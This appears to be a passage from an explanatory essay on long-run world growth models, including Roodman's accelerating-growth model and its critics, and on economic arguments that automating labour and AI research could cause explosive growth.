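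Garfinkel also ran a regression on population data up to 1700. He estimated a scale effect between about −0.2 and 0.5, so he could not rule out exponential growth, where B is zero. The range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but its upper end is just below the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population. Garfinkel did not rely on the result because the underlying data are unreliable.

Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology, where researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to estimate how population changed. These records often show bursts of growth in particular regions, which the original studies tend to link to the start of intensive farming. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel's essay, questioned whether the method can track population when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel gave about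 a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for telling a smooth trend from a series of jumps.

Roodman mainly objected that Garfinkel tested whether B equals 1. He thought the important question was whether B is above zero, because any positive B leads to infinity.

Roodman also argued that any rival account needs an explicit model of its errors. Someone can draw an S-curve through the population data, or any other data, and make it "fit" by calling every gap an error. The curve can be tested only if they also state how the errors should behave, such as that each is independent of the last. An S-curve that levels off in 1950 would fail that test, because every later error would be in the same direction. The demand is fair, though Roodman's own model also fails the test.

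Christiano largely accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show acceleration. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for a continuous trend but provided little evidence against it. Without those figures, he still preferred a continuous trend as the simpler hypothesis. A model with separate growth rates for foraging, farming and industry has more parameters, so it ought to fit better, but he thought it fitted the data after 1500 very badly. Growth rose over several centuries, in the period with the best data, rather than jumping from a farming rate to an industrial one. He also predicted that Roodman's model would fit China's long population record better than a series of exponentials, but he did not present a test.

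Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. The arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in the Old World after 1500 was also an unusual event that probably helped population to surge. He thought the causes of growth seem to have changed, too. Early farming societies grew mainly by clearing land, spreading crops and animals, and improving their techniques through practice. Organised research played almost no part, and the economy got its energy from plants and muscle. He saw no strong reason for one equation with fixed parameters to cover both periods. Christiano answered that a long list of changes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all happen together.

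### Growth in phases

The economist Robin Hanson had developed the idea of separate phases in 2000, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. As Roodman describes it, Hanson modelled two million years of GWP as a sum of exponential terms, each with its own starting size and growth rate:

GWP = a₁e^(g₁t) + a₂e^(g₂t) + a₃e^(g₃t)

The slowest-growing term in the sum dominates at first because it starts out largest. A faster-growing term starts so small that its effect is negligible for a very long time, but it eventually overtakes the first and makes up nearly all of output. The growth rate stays nearly constant within each phase and rises between phases. With a fixed number of terms, output never becomes infinite, and its growth rate never exceeds that of the fastest-growing term.

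This model therefore predicts decades of steady growth in the middle of a phase. Christiano acknowledged that the recent slowdown is unlikely if growth accelerates continuously, but ordinary if growth follows a series of exponentials.

But even if growth has come in phases, it may not stay at its present rate. Hanson used the timing and size of past jumps to project another, after which the economy would double in days or weeks. He therefore expected very large changes within the next century. Roodman points out that if the jumps kept following this pattern, the phases would still end in a singularity.

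The projection relies on very few past jumps in growth, and the data provide little evidence about whether there will be another. Roodman came to think it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more of them.

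## What the predicted infinity means and how it is used in arguments about AI

Roodman does not expect world output to become infinite in 2047 or at any other date. He raises the possibility that the old pattern of accelerating growth has ended. Aeronautics, for example, advanced far more in the half-century before the first Moon landing and the first Boeing 747 flights than in the half-century from then until he wrote.

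He also gives a deeper interpretation, that the infinity marks the point where the model stops applying. Many good theories have a limited range. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate for slow objects but inaccurate for those moving near the speed of light. A factor that hardly matters within a theory's range becomes decisive outside it, so Roodman looked for what his own model neglects.

### Delays, resources and changes in behaviour

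Roodman's equations treat innovation as infinitely many tiny steps, each of which spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to develop and adopt, and that delay is enough to prevent an infinity. In his small example, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764, with a generation between each figure and the next. Another generation brings it to about 3.3 million. Output soon becomes absurdly large, but it stays finite however many generations pass.

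Production also needs energy and materials, which growth can use up. To explore this, Roodman added natural resources to his simulation with several inputs. Resources start out plentiful and slowly increase because sunlight keeps replenishing the living world, but economic activity depletes them, and a larger economy depletes them faster. At first, the natural increase makes the economy take off a thousand years earlier than it otherwise would. The take-off then causes resources to plunge, and GWP collapses with them.

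Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic. He notes that the simulation fixes the environmental harm caused by each unit of output, while real people can respond to a shortage, such as by switching to cleaner energy. Still, the simulation shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of growth without predicting that it continues forever. Roodman concludes that the infinities in simpler models are not a good reason to dismiss every model of accelerating growth.

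Davidson similarly argued that physical limits must eventually stop the acceleration, but that this is only weak evidence that they already have. In some growth models, the growth rate rises without limit but output is still finite at every date. He was very uncertain about how fast an economy could grow before hitting a bottleneck, though he put the chance that one would prevent growth of 30% a year below half. China's economy grew by almost 10% a year for four decades while catching up with richer countries, and bacterial populations can grow far faster than 30% a year.

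Roodman mainly concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. If the long-term pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI: "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." But output could also collapse, and he lists climate change, nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic among the possible causes. He thinks AI could bring major harm as well as major benefits.

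### How AI could restart the acceleration

The argument that AI could cause explosive growth builds on Kremer's loop between people and ideas. It has four steps:

1. Growth accelerated for thousands of years because more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas.
2. The acceleration stopped when fertility fell. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous.
3. AI systems that could do people's work, including research, would be something that extra output could buy.
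4. More output would therefore again mean more innovators, and growth could accelerate again.

To show how this would work, Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. He calls this an extreme fiction. The total supply of labour is then the number of human workers plus the number of robots, and the robots follow the usual equation for capital:

new robots per year = s × Y − δ × R

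Here Y is output, s is the share of output used to build robots, R is the number of robots, and δ is the fraction of robots that wear out each year. Labour is an endogenous input again, because the number of robots built depends on output.

In Roodman's worked case, his recent American estimate of φ, the technology-returns parameter, is too low for an explosion if the population is fixed. If output can buy labour that fully replaces people, the threshold for φ falls back to −9, and growth could still explode even with ideas getting harder to find at the American rate.

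Davidson reaches the same conclusion without using ancient history. He takes models that economists designed to explain growth since 1900 and changes one assumption, so that capital can replace labour. At present, extra laptops stop adding to output once there is nobody left to use them. If AI can also do the user's job, investment can keep raising output, and growth speeds up. In many of the models, this only requires that some amount of capital, however large, can do the work of any person. Garfinkel's doubts about the early data weaken the first step of the historical argument but do not affect Davidson's argument.

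The main difficulty is that AI might automate almost everything except some essential task, which would then limit growth. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich. Suppose machines make the bread and the cheese instantly, but a person still has to put them together. If each of the three stages used to take a third of the time, output would triple once and then stop growing, because it would be limited by how fast the person works. Something like this may be why a century of automation has not accelerated growth. For example, machines made farming much more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming became a small part of the economy.

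Full automation would remove the bottleneck. Davidson adds that growth could also surge temporarily without full automation, because a task that only people can do may take many years to become a large share of the economy. But he accepts that AI could make very impressive progress without causing explosive growth.

In 2021 he put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth. In an appendix he gives his own overall figure as about 30%. These are personal judgements made before ChatGPT was released.

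Economists in a survey he cites were far more sceptical. On average they expected output per head to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey gave them growth data only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

### Karnofsky's copying machine

Roodman's colleague Holden Karnofsky uses the argument in his essay series "Most Important Century", which proposes that this century could be the most important of all time. In *The Duplicator*, he sets AI aside at first and imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. Raising children takes many years and much of their parents' time, but a machine that copied adults would let population grow with output again.

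In his toy economy, 100 people produce 100 units a year, and every 10 units are enough to make one more copy of someone. The people's new ideas also raise productivity by 5% in the first year. Growth starts slowly, but the numbers eventually become too large for his spreadsheet. When he makes the population grow at a steady exponential rate instead, the spreadsheet runs for about 1,000 years without this problem.

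Karnofsky uses Roodman's model as a loose guide to what such a machine would do. If it restored the historical acceleration, the economy would be on course for infinite size within about a century. Natural limits would prevent that, but before reaching them the economy might double every year or even every month. He argues that advanced AI, or detailed computer simulations of people, could have a similar effect.

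He also considered how his argument would change if the historical pattern were wrong. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. If better data showed separate phases instead, he would rely on Hanson's projection of another jump in growth. The economic theory behind the copying machine would stay the same but lose some of its historical support.

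Hanson's projection is a weak substitute, because there is no strong reason to expect the phases to follow a regular pattern. Karnofsky accepts this and calls the projection a best guess. He needs neither projection for his broader purpose, which is to rebut the claim that steady growth is so normal that anyone predicting a break from it faces a very high burden of proof. Past changes in the growth rate count against that claim whether they came gradually or in jumps.

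### Whether, and when

Karnofsky's rebuttal uses history to show that explosive growth is possible, which is much safer than using Roodman's curve to predict a date. As Davidson points out, someone in 1750 who had never seen world growth above 0.3% a year could have ruled out 3% on the same grounds that people now rule out 30%. Someone in 5000 BCE could have ruled out 0.3%. The rebuttal works even if Roodman's equation is wrong, because it requires only that growth has risen enormously.

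A rise in annual growth to 30% by 2100 would still be faster than any earlier tenfold increase. The increase from 0.03% to 0.3% took about 6,000 years, and the one from 0.3% to 3% took more than 150. Davidson replies that these intervals have been getting shorter. But two intervals are weak evidence about how long a third tenfold increase would take, or whether it will happen.

Roodman's model could also be used to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. The argument would be that 30% growth is coming soon, only AI could cause it, and so AI must be coming soon. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* estimates the date this implies for transformative AI (TAI), which it defines as AI that could make the world economy grow ten times faster. Its median estimate, measured from Roodman's chart with a ruler, is about 2037. The post advises against using the model this way because other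 methods use more of the relevant information.

Davidson gives several reasons to reject the forecast. The predicted date has kept moving later. When Roodman added the data for 2000–2019, the explosion was still about 30 years away. The model also starts from growth of 7% a year, which the world economy has not reached.

His most important objection is that Roodman's model assumes more output leads to more people, a link that no longer holds. If AI restores that link, the curve might give a rough idea of what happens afterwards. But it cannot predict when that will happen, because the model assumes the link already holds.

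Even after that point, AI might not follow the human pattern. Companies can copy an AI system in moments, and running it may take more or fewer resources than supporting a person. Improving AI's abilities may be easier or harder than improving people's. People may also refuse to hand over some tasks to AI. Any of these differences could change the scale effect, so the value of 0.55 from human history might be far too low or far too high. Davidson thinks AI could accelerate growth sooner and more suddenly than Roodman's model predicts.

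### Models of AI research

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek take a more direct approach in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), modeling the feedback in AI research itself. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software can help design better chips, which can run more software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

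A simplified case with one sector shows what this condition means. It uses the same research equation as the semi-endogenous model:

growth rate of A = g × N × A^(−β)

A is now the quality of AI software, N is the number of researchers, g is their productivity, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling software quality lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, N is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1−β). Software progress then accelerates if β is below 1. If better software also raises output enough to pay for more chips, N rises faster than A, and an explosion is possible even with β somewhat above 1.

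The paper's calibrated simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Because the automation is assumed, the six years are not a forecast of when an explosion will happen. The singularity is a mathematical infinity, with the same limits as Roodman's. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

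Six years is far shorter than the 61 years that a smooth version of Roodman's curve takes to reach infinity, starting from 3% growth. Part of the difference may come from the starting growth rate, since AI hardware and software improve much faster than the world economy grows. Even with Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, something already growing at 30% a year would reach infinity in about six years. The comparison is rough because the 2026 model has several sectors that affect one another.

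Models like these usually treat researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Only increasing the research produced per unit of computing power is like adding researchers. Kremer's loop between people and ideas is thus an incomplete guide to AI, because a larger population of AI researchers may still be unable to do some of the work.

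### Too many researchers at once

Another objection applies even if AI can do all the research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, asks how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds no new idea if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

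Some steps also have to wait for others. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring more engineers, however many it hired, because they would still have to make changes and test them over several rounds. Similarly, in AI research, more chips can run more experiments at once, but they do not shorten an experiment in which each calculation depends on the one before.

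The usual growth models have no such limit. With enough researchers, technology in them can advance as fast as one likes. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or machines can use at once. Better tools raise the ceiling, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates large teams of AI agents. What happens after automation depends on how quickly it rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual result holds.
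- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This makes past data less informative. In the one-sector equation above, steady progress requires the number of researchers to grow β times as fast as software quality. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, β must be below 1, and the usual model predicts an explosion once AI takes over the research. Trammell shows that an explosion need not follow if there is a ceiling. He thinks research effort has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little from historical growth rates about what would happen when effort became abundant.

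He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and results without years of training, which might allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. They could also become better at choosing experiments, which would speed up research without adding researchers. Nobody has properly measured how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start duplicating one another's work.

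*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion. It uses the ratio of the strength of AI's feedback on research to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is below 1, each round of development produces smaller gains than the last. If it is above 1, the gains build on one another, but when research is very fast, the length of a development cycle limits how quickly they accumulate. This applies Roodman's point about delays to AI research. The paper adds that increasing difficulty can later end a period of acceleration.

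### Signs of the loop so far

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI companies report that using AI already speeds up their research. Such reports are consistent with either the start of a self-reinforcing loop or a one-time gain from useful new tools. To tell the two apart, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* proposes measuring, among other things, how strong the feedback is and how well improvements carry over into the next AI system.

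For world growth to accelerate, AI would also have to raise output enough to pay for still more AI. Davidson reports that the economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests of whether the wider economy was heading for explosive growth, using US data up to about 2014. Five suggested that it was not, and a simple extrapolation of the other two put explosive growth around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth by 2040, but he expected the first signs to appear in AI itself, before they reached national statistics. He also cites Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind its cutting edge.
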